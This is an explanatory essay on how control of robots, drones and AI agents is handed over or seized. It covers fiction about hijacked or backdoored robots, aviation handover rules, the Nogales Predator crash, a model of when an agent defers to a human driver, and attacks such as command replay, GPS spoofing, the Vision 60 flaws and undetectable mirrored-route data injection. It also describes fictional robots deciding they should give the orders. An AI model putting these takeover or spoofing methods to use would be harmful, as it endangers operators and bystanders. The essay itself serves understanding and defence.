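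The rewriting doesn't secure the geth's loyalty for long. In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the quarians, who created the geth, attack them. The geth accept control by the Reapers to avoid being destroyed, even though their arithmetic is correct.

### Asimov's Second Law and the question of who may give orders

All these robots have particular masters, whom somebody replaces, but Isaac Asimov's robots must obey humans in general. As Slocombe and Dennis quote it, the Second Law requires that a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", except where an order would conflict with the First Law's ban on harming people. It doesn't mention owners, employers or officers. Read as a rule about authority, it lets any human command any robot, so a person can hardly hijack one.

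In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), two young men meet the robot Andrew on a road and order him to take himself apart. He has to comply because the Second Law, which requires him to obey humans, outranks his duty to protect himself. A member of his owner's family arrives in time to stop them.

*The Naked Sun* (1957) shows how the rule can endanger people as well. On the planet Solaria, 20,000 humans live far apart on estates with about 10,000 robots each, and everybody believes that robots can't take part in a killing. Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, is investigating the murder of a scientist, Rikaine Delmarre, when somebody poisons the head of security. Baley works out how. One person could tell a robot to put a harmless-sounding liquid into some water, and another robot to serve the water to a guest. Neither robot would know enough to refuse. Baley concludes that the First Law forbids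 only harm that the robot knows about.

The roboticist Jothan Leebig used the same gap against Delmarre. He arranged for a robot with detachable limbs to hand over its arm during a quarrel between Delmarre and his wife, Gladia, who struck him with it. Leebig also plans warships with robot brains that would not know that enemy ships have people aboard. Because robots obey orders, he can use them to cause harm by controlling what they know, without altering their loyalty or rules.

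An obvious fix is to let the robot judge which humans deserve obedience. Asimov tried this in ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which a manufacturer wants robots that can tell a responsible adult from a child or a criminal. Two robots decide that bodily form is irrelevant to who counts as human, and conclude that they are the humans best qualified to give orders. They reach this conclusion without outside tampering, by making the judgment their makers assigned to them.

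### Where loyalty lives, and who is to blame

Writers who put loyalty in the robot's mind treat a takeover as something done to the robot. Murderbot is still on Mensah's side while the override is loading, so GrayCris would be to blame for anything its body did next. Rescuing it means removing the module. Slocombe and Dennis reason similarly about Ganaka Pit and find that Murderbot was not to blame, although it did kill the miners. Breq judges herself more harshly for killing Awn. She was built to obey, but she managed to shoot Mianaai a moment later, so she can't be sure she was unable to refuse.

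A robot can be innocent of what it did while hijacked and still be unsafe to have around. DeCandido thinks that Data should never again be third in command after "Brothers", and complains that the episode has no consequences for anyone. One of his readers argues that Data has won the legal rights of a person and must accept the responsibilities too. Another answers that Soong made Data act without his knowledge or consent, so Data is the victim. Christopher L. Bennett adds that many human officers kept their posts after aliens controlled their minds, and that Soong, apparently the only person who knew how to do this to Data, was dying. These readers are partly answering different questions, some about blame and some about safety. Even if Data is blameless, he can still carry a backdoor, and Picard could reasonably restrict his access to the ship until somebody had removed it.

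If loyalty is a setting, as it appears to be for the T-850 and K-2SO, whoever chose the setting is to blame for what the robot does. The Empire is then responsible for what K-2SO did on Ghorman, and the rebels likewise deserve some of the credit for his courage. Rescue also becomes hard to define, because Imperial engineers could recapture K-2SO, restore his factory program and say that they had rescued him from the rebels. They would be using the same tools as the rebels, and their claim to him is older. Audiences side with the rebels because the rebels have the better cause, which has nothing to do with who K-2SO really is.

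Even when a captured body had an original self, freeing the body may not restore that self. In *Ancillary Sword* (2014), Mianaai uses implants to turn a seventeen-year-old lieutenant, Tisarwat, into another of her bodies. Breq has the implants removed. The young woman who wakes up is neither Mianaai nor the earlier Tisarwat, and she has to live with memories of having been both.

If a robot can refuse its new controller, that is some evidence that it has become more than a tool. K-2SO argues with Cassian, but his frankness comes from the reprogramming, and he stays. The T-800 disobeys John only to protect him. Murderbot is the strongest example. At the end of *All Systems Red*, Mensah buys its contract and offers it a free life at her home, with its memories intact and its governor still disabled. It likes her, but it doesn't want even a kind person to decide its future, so it leaves on a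 cargo ship without telling her.

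## How control is handed over on purpose

On long drone flights, control routinely passes to a new pilot every couple of hours. Crews also pass drones from the airfield that launched them to stations elsewhere, and a delivery robot stuck at a blocked pavement can signal a remote driver to take over. In most of these handovers, the machine carries on as normal. But a handover that goes wrong can destroy the machine, even if every command comes from someone authorized to give it.

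### One station in command at a time

Civil aviation has detailed rules for handing over a drone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes standards that countries adapt into their own regulations. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's version, *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), defines a handover as passing piloting control from one remote pilot station to another. A switchover changes only the data link, for instance from a direct radio to a satellite, and leaves the same station in control.

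The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) lists what a drone company's handover procedure must ensure. Before the transfer, the receiving station must be available, within link range and of a type approved for that aircraft. The station's control settings must match the aircraft's current configuration. The incoming pilot gets a briefing on the aircraft's position, nearby traffic, the weather, any faults and the state of the link. The outgoing pilot remains responsible until the incoming pilot confirms having control, and the outgoing station must be able to keep or regain control if the transfer fails.

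Only one station may actively control the aircraft at any time. The receiving station may watch the other station, but it should send no commands until it has control. Sierra Leone's rules also require that the receiving station can confirm its link to the aircraft is good enough before a handover begins.

A handover changes whose commands pass the robot's authorisation check. Before it, the robot accepts driving commands from station A and refuses them from station B. Afterwards it does the reverse. The robot should make both changes in one step, because otherwise it will briefly obey both stations or neither.

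Network delays complicate a handover. Suppose driver A tells a delivery robot to go forward, the message is held up for two seconds, and in that time A hands over to driver B, who tells the robot to stop. The robot must refuse A's message when it arrives, even though A had authority when sending it. If B later hands the robot back to A, the robot could accept A's old message. One solution is to number the turns. A's first turn is 1, B's is 2 and A's next is 3, and the robot accepts only commands that carry the current number.

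B's confirmation can also get lost, in which case A may conclude that the transfer failed and try to take the robot back while B is driving it. Adding more confirmations doesn't remove the doubt, because the last message can always get lost. The robot therefore needs its own record of who is in command, and both stations need to be able to read it. Sierra Leone's rules similarly require a link that lets the aircraft establish "unambiguously and at any time" that an authorised station is controlling it.

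A handover is itself a kind of command. An intruder who can trigger one doesn't need to forge steering messages, because the robot will treat the intruder's station as the rightful one. An emergency is a tempting time to try this because crews are in a hurry. Fiji's rules therefore require the company to authenticate and authorise the receiving station even in an unplanned handover.

Letting the outgoing station regain control after a failed transfer also creates a security risk. It could take the robot back an hour later, when the station's driver has gone off shift. A sensible design removes this ability soon after the incoming driver confirms the transfer.

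These rules are still spreading. ICAO's *Annex 6, Part IV*, the international standard that Fiji adapted, was due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. In April 2026, Eugenio Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on ICAO's drone panel, wrote in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission had recommended postponing that date to November 2030.

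### Sharing a drone between allied forces

Military alliances want one country's unit to be able to use another's drone. To do this, the drone and the foreign control station must exchange messages in a common format. NATO's standardisation agreement for this is STANAG 4586. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* dates its ratification to 2002 and lists five levels of interoperability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels*, a NATO slide from 1999, shows how the higher levels build on one another.

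| Level | What the other unit's station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly, through somebody else |
| 2 | Receive data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Level 2, and control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Level 3, and fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Level 4, and launch and recover the drone |

A station at level 1 or 2 has no control of the drone. At level 3, one party can fly the drone while another points its camera, so the rule of one commander at a time has to apply to each function separately. Level 4 suits missions where a crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing and another crew flies the drone in between.

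The levels describe what a station is technically able to do, but don't settle whether it is allowed to do so on a given day. NATO notes in the agreement's scope that levels 3 to 5 assume a plan of operations in which a unit other than the drone's own controls it or its payload. The agreement doesn't supply that plan, so two armies with compatible equipment could still disagree about who controls the drone. It doesn't cover the crews' skill either. Compliance therefore makes full interoperability possible but isn't enough to achieve it.

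NATO has since extended the approach beyond aircraft with a related agreement, STANAG 4817, which covers unmanned systems in all domains, including at sea. Brett Steadman, who chairs the team responsible for the agreement, told Janes that it provides a common architecture and standard interfaces at several layers of command.

### The drone that lost its engine at Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in the Arizona desert while patrolling the southern US border for US Customs and Border Protection. The drone had a wingspan of 20 metres and could weigh up to 4.5 tonnes. It hit the ground about 10 nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport, within 100 yards of a house, but hurt no one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

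The pilot, an employee of the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, sat at one of two nearly identical consoles. At the other, a Border Patrol agent operated the camera. As the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains, the consoles had matching levers whose functions depended on which console was flying the aircraft. One of them, the condition lever, worked as follows:

| Position of the lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
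|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. If control moved to that console before anyone pushed the lever forward, the engine would stop.

The pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 for his second turn of the night. Shortly afterward, one of his screens went blank, then came back with frozen data. He decided to fly from the camera console, and the Border Patrol agent got up and left the control station. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and for matching the levers before the transfer. The pilot didn't consult the checklist, and later told investigators he had been in a hurry.

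The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) uses recorded data to reconstruct what followed. Control moved to the second console at 3:32:57. One second later, the data showed that console's lever in the stop position, and at 3:33:01 an engine warning appeared on a lower display. The alarm also sounded, but every fault set off the same tone, and a technician in the room assumed that it concerned the satellite link. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and didn't know why.

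The camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. The pilot couldn't tell whether the second console was controlling the aircraft and told the technician that it had frozen as well, although it was working. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

Instead, the pilot and the technician shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link routine, a fail-safe in which it climbs and circles by itself until a station regains contact. But without engine power, the drone could only glide. It had already switched off several systems to save its battery, including the satellite link, which was the backup channel and was also needed for the automatic restart. The drone sank below the line of sight of the ground antennas, and attempts to reconnect failed.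 An instructor who arrived after the shutdown looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong position.

The aircraft carried out a command to close its fuel valve that nobody had intended to send. The command would have passed every check in the acceptance rule. It was fresh, and it came over a genuine link from a console with authority to fly the aircraft. Even the operator was technically the same, because the pilot had only changed seats.

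The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor who was supposed to be in the room. The pilot had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for 27. On the Predator A, pilots did not have to match this lever between consoles. His training records showed he had not completed five events, including handover procedures on the ground and in the air. A trainee official had orally approved him to fly on condition that an instructor was present.

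In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put more weight on the design. They describe the pilot's mistake as mode confusion, in which a person overlooks what state a system is in, so it behaves in a way they don't expect. They recommend a warning and an automatic block on any transfer while the controls do not match. Earlier incidents support their view. In July 2004 the same thing had happened to a similar General Atomics drone operated by the US Coast Guard, although that crew restarted the engine. The consoles at the Predator's station had also frozen 16 times in under five months, so an emergency change of seats was foreseeable.

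After the crash, somebody proposed a block of this kind for the Predator's station. When the NTSB wrote its recommendations in October 2007, it had not yet received the design details needed to judge whether the change worked. A block also has a drawback. A pilot whose console has frozen needs to switch consoles quickly, and the frozen one may report its lever positions wrongly. It would be safer to show the pilot which lever is mismatched and allow a deliberate override.

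A handover checklist can also cause an accident by distracting the pilot from flying. On 7 June 2016, a launch crew in Nevada handed an MQ-9A Reaper, the US Air Force's name for the armed Predator B, to the crew that was to fly its training mission. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force pilot's checklist distraction led to Reaper crash*, the receiving pilot set the power too low to hold level flight. The U.S. Air Force accident report adds that the nose was still pointing up and that the pilot, preoccupied with the checklist, missed the visible and audible stall warnings. When a crew member pointed out the stall, the pilot added power without following the recovery procedure, and the Reaper spiralled into the ground. The Nogales accident differed in that the pilot skipped checklist steps that belonged before the transfer. Matching the settings automatically would relieve pilots of part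 of the work of both completing the checklist and flying the aircraft.

### Starting a new controller where the old one stopped

The same mismatch can arise between two automatic controllers, with no levers or people involved. Suppose a delivery robot is climbing a ramp when a new motor controller replaces the old one. The controller works from the error, which is the difference between the speed the robot should have and the speed it has. A common design computes the push to give the motor like this:

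output = 2 × error + stored term

The stored term is a running total of past errors. On the ramp, the motor has to push against gravity even when the speed error is close to zero. The stored term supplies that steady push.

At the moment of transfer, the old controller's output is 6 and the error is 0.5. The first part of the new controller's formula gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its stored term has to start at 5 for the output to stay at 6. If the stored term starts at zero, as it would in a controller that somebody has just switched on, the output drops from 6 to 1 and the robot sags back down the ramp. The general rule for the starting value is:

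stored term = old output − 2 × error

Engineers call a changeover that follows this rule a bumpless transfer. Without it, the robot would recover eventually, but not smoothly. If the stored term grows each second by the size of the error, a constant error of 0.5 would take ten seconds to rebuild the missing 5. In practice the error would increase as the robot slowed, so the stored term would grow faster and the robot would probably overshoot its proper speed.

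Running the new controller in the background can make the jump worse. While the old controller is driving the motor, the new one can't reduce the error, so its stored term keeps growing. After a minute with an error of 0.5, the stored term would reach 30, and the controller would output 31 when it took over. The usual remedy is to keep resetting the standby controller's stored term so that its output always equals the active controller's. It can then take over at any moment without a jump.

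The Predator's fuel lever could have worked similarly. When the second console received control, it could have left the fuel valve as it was until the pilot moved the lever to the matching position, and only then let the lever control the valve. The drawback is that the lever's position would briefly not show what the engine was doing, so the display would have to make this obvious.

Bumpless transfer also preserves the old controller's mistakes. If the old controller's output was wrong because a sensor had failed or an intruder had altered the set-point, the new controller starts with the same wrong output. A safety controller that takes over because the old one has become dangerous may therefore do better to let the output change suddenly.

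### When an AI agent should wait for a person

An AI agent in charge of a robot has to decide when to ask a person to take over, and what to do if nobody replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) examines this problem for teams of people and software agents. In earlier methods, the agent made a single choice and either decided for itself or handed the decision to a person and waited. It based this choice on the expected value of each option, its own uncertainty or the harm a mistake could do. In a team, a person who doesn't answer can then hold up everyone whose work depends on the decision.

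Scerri and colleagues replace the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions. In their notation, A means the agent tries to decide, H means it passes the decision to a human, and D means it changes the team's arrangements to gain time, such as by postponing a meeting. In the strategy ADH, the agent tries to decide, postpones the deadline if it can't, and finally asks a human.

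A simplified example shows what such a calculation involves. A delivery robot finds its pavement blocked. A remote driver's decision about the way round would be worth 10, and the robot's own would be worth 6. Each minute of waiting costs 1, and replies arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per minute. In a very short time *dt*, waiting costs *dt* and brings a reply with probability *r* × *dt*. The reply is worth 10 − 6 = 4 more than the robot's own decision, so waiting pays only if

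*r* × (10 − 6) > 1

The rate must exceed 0.25 a minute, which means an average wait of less than four minutes. If the driver takes two minutes on average, waiting is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the robot should ask. At an average of five minutes, waiting is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot should choose its own way round.

With these fixed numbers, a time limit never helps. If the robot was right to wait for the first minute, it is right to wait for the hundredth, because nothing in the calculation has changed. In practice, though, silence is a sign that the driver may never have seen the request. Scerri and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks by email and can't tell whether anyone has read the message.

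Suppose there is an 80% chance that the driver has seen the robot's request, in which case replies arrive at 0.5 a minute, and a 20% chance that no reply will ever come. Let *p* be the robot's current estimate that the driver has seen it. Waiting pays while *p* × 0.5 × 4 > 1, or in other words while *p* is above one half. After *t* minutes of silence the estimate has fallen to

*p* = 0.8e^(−0.5*t*) / (0.8e^(−0.5*t*) + 0.2)

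It reaches one half after about 2.8 minutes. The robot should therefore ask, wait that long and then decide for itself, a strategy Scerri and colleagues write as HA. This is worth about 6.6 on average, compared with 6 for never asking. Waiting indefinitely would be disastrous in the one case in five where the message was lost.

Getting more time can make it worthwhile to ask even a slow driver. Suppose the robot can tell the customer that the groceries will be five minutes late, and that waiting those five minutes then does no further harm. The driver who needs five minutes on average has a 63% chance of replying in that time, and 63% of 4 is about 2.5. If the harm from annoying the customer is less than 2.5, the robot should send the apology and ask the driver.

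Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain, to choose among strategies. In their experiments, the agent made more decisions itself as the penalty for handing over control rose. It also acted more independently when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was very low or very high, and deferred to people more when that penalty was in between. One plausible reason is that an agent with a low penalty for postponing can wait for better information without bothering anyone, while one with a high penalty has no time to ask.

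Scerri and colleagues tried the method for more than six months in their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give talks and ordered lunch. An earlier version with one-shot transfers of control had failed badly. The later one made many thousands of decisions about when to ask, and often passed control back and forth several times when a user didn't respond. They judged its choices consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and a mistake about a meeting does much less harm than one about a moving machine.

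Some users wanted certain decisions always to come to them, whatever the result of the calculation, so the team added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. These constraints matter for robots because the agent supplies the estimates that determine whether it asks. If the delivery robot wrongly rates its own decision at 9 instead of 6, the gain from waiting shrinks to 1, and it will ask only drivers who reply in under a minute on average. An overconfident agent therefore keeps control even when its arithmetic is correct. A firm rule, such as always asking before crossing a main road, doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

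The human decision may be worth much less than 10 if the driver has been watching three other robots and answers quickly without understanding the situation. Fiji's aviation rules require a briefing for this reason, and a robot could send its camera view and recent movements with the question.

### One AI in several robot bodies

In all these cases, a new controller takes over the same body. Designers have also explored letting an AI agent move between bodies while keeping its identity. A hotel guest might talk to an agent on a screen at reception, then hear the same voice, with the same memory of the conversation, from the robot that carries the luggage. In *Leveraging robot embodiment to facilitate trust and smoothness*, Reig and Forlizzi (2019) use the term "re-embodiment" for one social intelligence occupying several physical robots.

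In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (2019), Luria, Reig and colleagues asked whether agents should be bound to a single body as people are. Participants acted out encounters with agents that stayed in one body, moved between bodies, or moved into a body that already housed another agent (co-embodiment). They were comfortable with agents that changed bodies and found the service smoother and more efficient, but they were more worried when a task required expertise or concentration. For example, a guest might be happy to hear the receptionist's voice come out of the luggage robot, but uneasy if the same agent then began to drive the car.

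The study measured how people felt about the change, not whether control had moved. One company server might run both the screen and the luggage robot throughout and change only which of them speaks, so the guest would see a handover when none had taken place. Alternatively, the first machine might copy the agent's software and memory to the second. The rule of one commander at a time would then require the first copy to stop, because two agents with the same name could make conflicting promises to the same guest.

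Impostors can exploit people's ease with an agent moving from one machine to another. Guests believe they are dealing with the same agent when it has a familiar voice and knows their name, but a stranger's robot could use a recording and a stolen booking. The robot can check a signed handover from the reception system, and the guest needs a similar check, such as a code that appears on both machines.

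The same group at Carnegie Mellon University has continued the work. *Human-Robot Collaboration with Distributed and Embodied Intelligence*, by Zimmerman and Steinfeld, lists studies from 2021 on how agents that change bodies should recognise customers and on how robots recover from failures. Re-embodiment is hard after a breakdown because, for example, a luggage robot that fails in a corridor can't send information to its replacement. The second robot can continue only if the first had been saving its task and progress somewhere else.

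## Radio links, false position signals and captured drones

In an authorised handover, one control station gives up the machine as another takes it over. An outsider, without the first station's cooperation, can send the machine commands by radio, send it false position signals, or seize it after it lands.

### Forged, repeated and drowned-out commands

If a delivery robot doesn't authenticate the radio messages it receives, an outsider can insert forged commands among the driver's or impersonate the driver's tablet. If the robot doesn't check that each command is new, the outsider can replay old ones. Replay can only repeat movements the driver has already ordered, but a "forward" command that was safe on an empty pavement may not be safe at the kerb.

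An outsider can do more from the middle of the link, where messages in both directions pass through the outsider's equipment. The outsider can then drop or change the driver's commands, or change the robot's reports so that the driver's screen no longer shows what the robot is doing.

Jamming is a cruder attack that fills the channel with radio noise until the receiver can't pick out the real signal. The driver loses control but the jammer doesn't gain it, so the robot's own programming, including any fail-safe, determines what it does next. Authentication doesn't help, because the robot has no readable message to check.

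| Interference | Can the outsider choose what the machine does? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No | A second channel, or navigation that needs no signal |
| Replay | Only from commands already sent | A freshness check |
| Injection, or posing as the operator | Yes | Authentication |
| False satellite position | To some extent, through the autopilot | A check on the position itself |

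Losing the link can be dangerous even if nobody else gains control. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. He also says a delay of a twentieth of a second can make such a robot miss a step on the stairs. That should apply mainly to robots that depend on the remote link to balance, since a robot that balances with its own computer can stay standing after losing contact with its driver.

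### The Vision 60 robot dog

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, and its users include armed forces. In October 2025 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three weaknesses in the robot that two groups of researchers had found. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) rates the most serious at 9.2 out of 10. It was in the link between the robot and the operator's tablet, which had no encryption or authentication. An outsider could gain full control by recording real traffic and repeating it, or by posing as the tablet and sending any valid command. The robot accepts remote connections over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, so the outsider would not always have to be nearby.

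The researchers also found login details for the robot's Wi-Fi and onboard computer in the controller app. The details were encrypted, but INCIBE warns that an attacker could still use them to take full control. Storing such secrets in an app is risky because anyone with a copy can study it.

In July 2026 a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), described three more weaknesses, this time in version 5.5.0 of the app:

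- The control system had no login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, move it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop.
- A second controller could join while the rightful operator was at work. With a modified app, an outsider could watch the video and partly interact with the robot, and the operator would stay connected and notice nothing.
- Messages had no cryptographic protection. An outsider on the local network could disconnect the operator, open a separate session and keep the operator from regaining control.

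Because the robot has no login, the Wi-Fi password has to control who can command it, but the password only limits who can join the network. A technician who joins to read a sensor can therefore also walk the robot into a wall. In terms of the acceptance rule, the robot has no authorisation check.

A second controller breaks the aviation principle that only one station may command a machine at a time. This could be harder to handle than an open takeover, since an operator who sees the robot behaving oddly will probably suspect a fault. The third weakness combines hijacking with lockout, because an operator who has lost the session can't count on an emergency stop that travels over the same link.

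INCIBE reported no fix for either set of weaknesses. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still listed the July weaknesses as unfixed. Ghost Robotics may have sent its customers a fix without announcing it, but an owner who relies on public notices has nothing to install. The two advisories number their versions differently, so it is also unclear whether the 2025 weaknesses remain in the newer software. The American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no actual attacks when it added its assessment to INCIBE's public record of the lockout weakness, but it did so on the day of publication, which is too early to show much.

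Weaknesses like these are common among published robot flaws. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of such flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific entries describe attacks that work over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. These figures don't show what share of robots an outsider could take over, because they cover only published flaws and researchers tend to look where a machine is easiest to reach.

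### The drone that went down because it seemed to be rising

An outsider can steer a drone by falsifying the position it calculates, even if the drone authenticates every command. Most drones calculate their position from satellite signals, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). These signals are weak by the time they reach the drone because the satellites are far away, so an outsider can send the receiver stronger, false ones. This is called spoofing.

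Suppose an operator tells a drone to hover over a certain spot. The autopilot can't see the spot, so it keeps the reported position there instead. If spoofing adds an error to the report, then

reported position = true position + error

and the autopilot will hold the drone at

true position = ordered position − error

If a drone's position reading is wrong by 5 metres to the east, the drone settles 5 metres west of its intended position. The operator's link is working, and nobody has sent a false steering command.

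In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin tested this at White Sands in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the team sent false signals from a hilltop to the university's own small helicopter drone, which was hovering about 18 metres up and 620 metres away. In the most dramatic trials, the signals made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the autopilot drove it towards the ground. The drone took its height from an altimeter, but the false signals still worked because it used the satellite figure for vertical speed.

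The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls the test the first clear proof that spoofing can commandeer a drone. Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control in three dimensions, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The spoofer has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and allow for how the autopilot will react. They found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer one precisely.

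It is also unclear how typical the drone was. The team says it was in the same condition as when the manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, sold it. But according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the drone had a mode for flying without GPS, which was off because the test called for a drone that relied on GPS. Both may be true if buyers had to switch the mode on themselves. The test therefore shows what can happen to a drone that relies on one source of position, but gives little evidence of how well the drone would have performed in the other mode.

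The team recommended requiring civilian drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms) to resist spoofing. Their own test drone weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would have exempted it. They also wanted the satellites to sign their signals cryptographically so that receivers could authenticate them. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered such a service since July 2025. A signature shows that a satellite produced the signal, but an outsider could still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it after a delay, so a receiver also has to check that the signal is recent.

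### Drones off course over the Baltic and Kyiv

Spoofing is now routine in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, send false positions to Ukrainian drones heading for Russian refineries and ports. In May 2026 Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. Their signals reach up to 450 kilometres. One stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia. The interference was still altering the drones' flight paths in November, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026).

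Lithuania says that Russia is steering the drones into NATO airspace. Russia has had some control over them, because its signals changed where they went. Choosing where they come down would be much harder. The Texas team had to track a hovering drone constantly and accurately from half a kilometre away, and these drones are fast and much farther away. The reported incidents would look the same if Russia were only pushing drones away from its own territory, without choosing where they landed.

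Ukraine's own system is named Lima after the false position it gives. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) reprints the opening of a New York Times report by Kim Barker and Oleksandra Mykolyshyn. The reporters were following a car to see the system's antennas near Kyiv when the car's navigation placed it in Lima, 7,628 miles away. Ukraine doesn't run the interference all the time because civilians depend on the same satellites. RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, cautions that wartime reports on such systems may contain errors or deliberate misinformation.

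A false position in Peru isn't much use for steering a drone over Ukraine. Any navigation program that checks whether a reading is plausible will reject a jump across the Atlantic, which leaves the drone in much the same state as jamming would. So although the Lima system sends false signals, it probably works mostly by depriving drones of navigation.

An armed drone is still dangerous after it loses navigation. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* describes two "domes" of interference over Kyiv that block drones guided by satellite or radio but let autonomous ones through. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that jammed drones fall back on their onboard systems to select targets. Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (2026) reports that they now strike wherever they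 happen to be, and that the interference can neither bring them down nor redirect them. All three reports rely on one source, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, who follows Russian drones closely but is also arguing for more missiles to shoot them down.

Russia has responded by making its drones less dependent on outside signals. Murdoch (2026) explains in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* that some Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. False satellit​e signals have little effect on a drone that navigates this way. If it also carries no radio, an outsider has no command channel to use, and its own operator cannot call it off.

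### A robot that drives the mirror image of its route

In these cases somebody eventually notices that the drone is in the wrong place. Jun Ueda and Hyukbin Kwon of the Georgia Institute of Technology found that an intruder could change the route of some robots without anything ever looking wrong in the operator's data, provided the intruder can alter messages both to and from the robot.

Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks*, start with an ordinary two-wheeled robot. Let *x* be its distance ahead of the starting point, *y* its distance to the left, and *θ* the angle it has turned to the left. The operator sets a speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. The robot then moves according to three equations:

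rate of change of *x* = *v* cos *θ*

rate of change of *y* = *v* sin *θ*

rate of change of *θ* = *ω*

If *ω* changes sign, every left turn becomes a right turn, and *θ* and *y* change sign too, but *x* stays the same because the cosine of an angle doesn't depend on the angle's sign. The robot drives the mirror image of its route. If the intruder also changes the signs of *y* and *θ* in the robot's reports, the reported numbers fit the equations for the original command exactly.

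Suppose the operator tells the robot to go forward 3 metres, turn left and go forward 2 metres. The robot turns right instead of left, so it ends up 4 metres from where it should be, but the altered report puts it 2 metres to the left, as ordered. Corrections don't reveal the problem either. If the operator nudges the robot left, it moves right and the altered report shows a move to the left. Because the reports match the commands, the method works whatever program is steering.

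The trick depends on the robot moving the same way to the left as to the right. A robot with a worn wheel that always pulled to the left would suddenly appear to pull to the right. The surroundings can also reveal the intruder, for example if the robot hits a wall and the operator's map shows it stuck in the middle of an open floor.

Ueda and Kwon tried the method on a small research robot and filmed it from above. The video showed the robot on the mirrored path, while the controller recorded it following its route as accurately as in a normal run. In a second version, they halved the speed commands and doubled the reported distances, and the robot drove a half-size copy of the route. The intruder has to know the robot's starting position and direction, but not its weight, its wheel size or how its controller works.

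The same group then tested a pair of robot arms with colleagues in Japan (Kwon, Kawase and colleagues, 2024, *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*). A person moved one arm in Atlanta while a matching arm in Tokyo copied it and sent back the forces it met. With the tampering on, the Tokyo arm swung the opposite way from the Atlanta arm. When the Tokyo arm hit a metal block, the force it sent back was reversed too.

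Mirroring the movement worked only for the sideways joint. Gravity pulls the arm down whatever the commands are, so swapping up and down would have changed the behaviour the operator saw. An arm that cancels out its own weight locally would not have this protection. Doubling the movement failed altogether, partly because an arm's motion doesn't scale up neatly, and the resulting wild values would have exposed the tampering.

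Encryption did not stop the mirroring. The team used a type of encryption that lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read, which helps keep a robot's data private. The same property lets an intruder alter a number without reading it. A scheme that also authenticated each message would have rejected the altered ones, unless the intruder had the keys.

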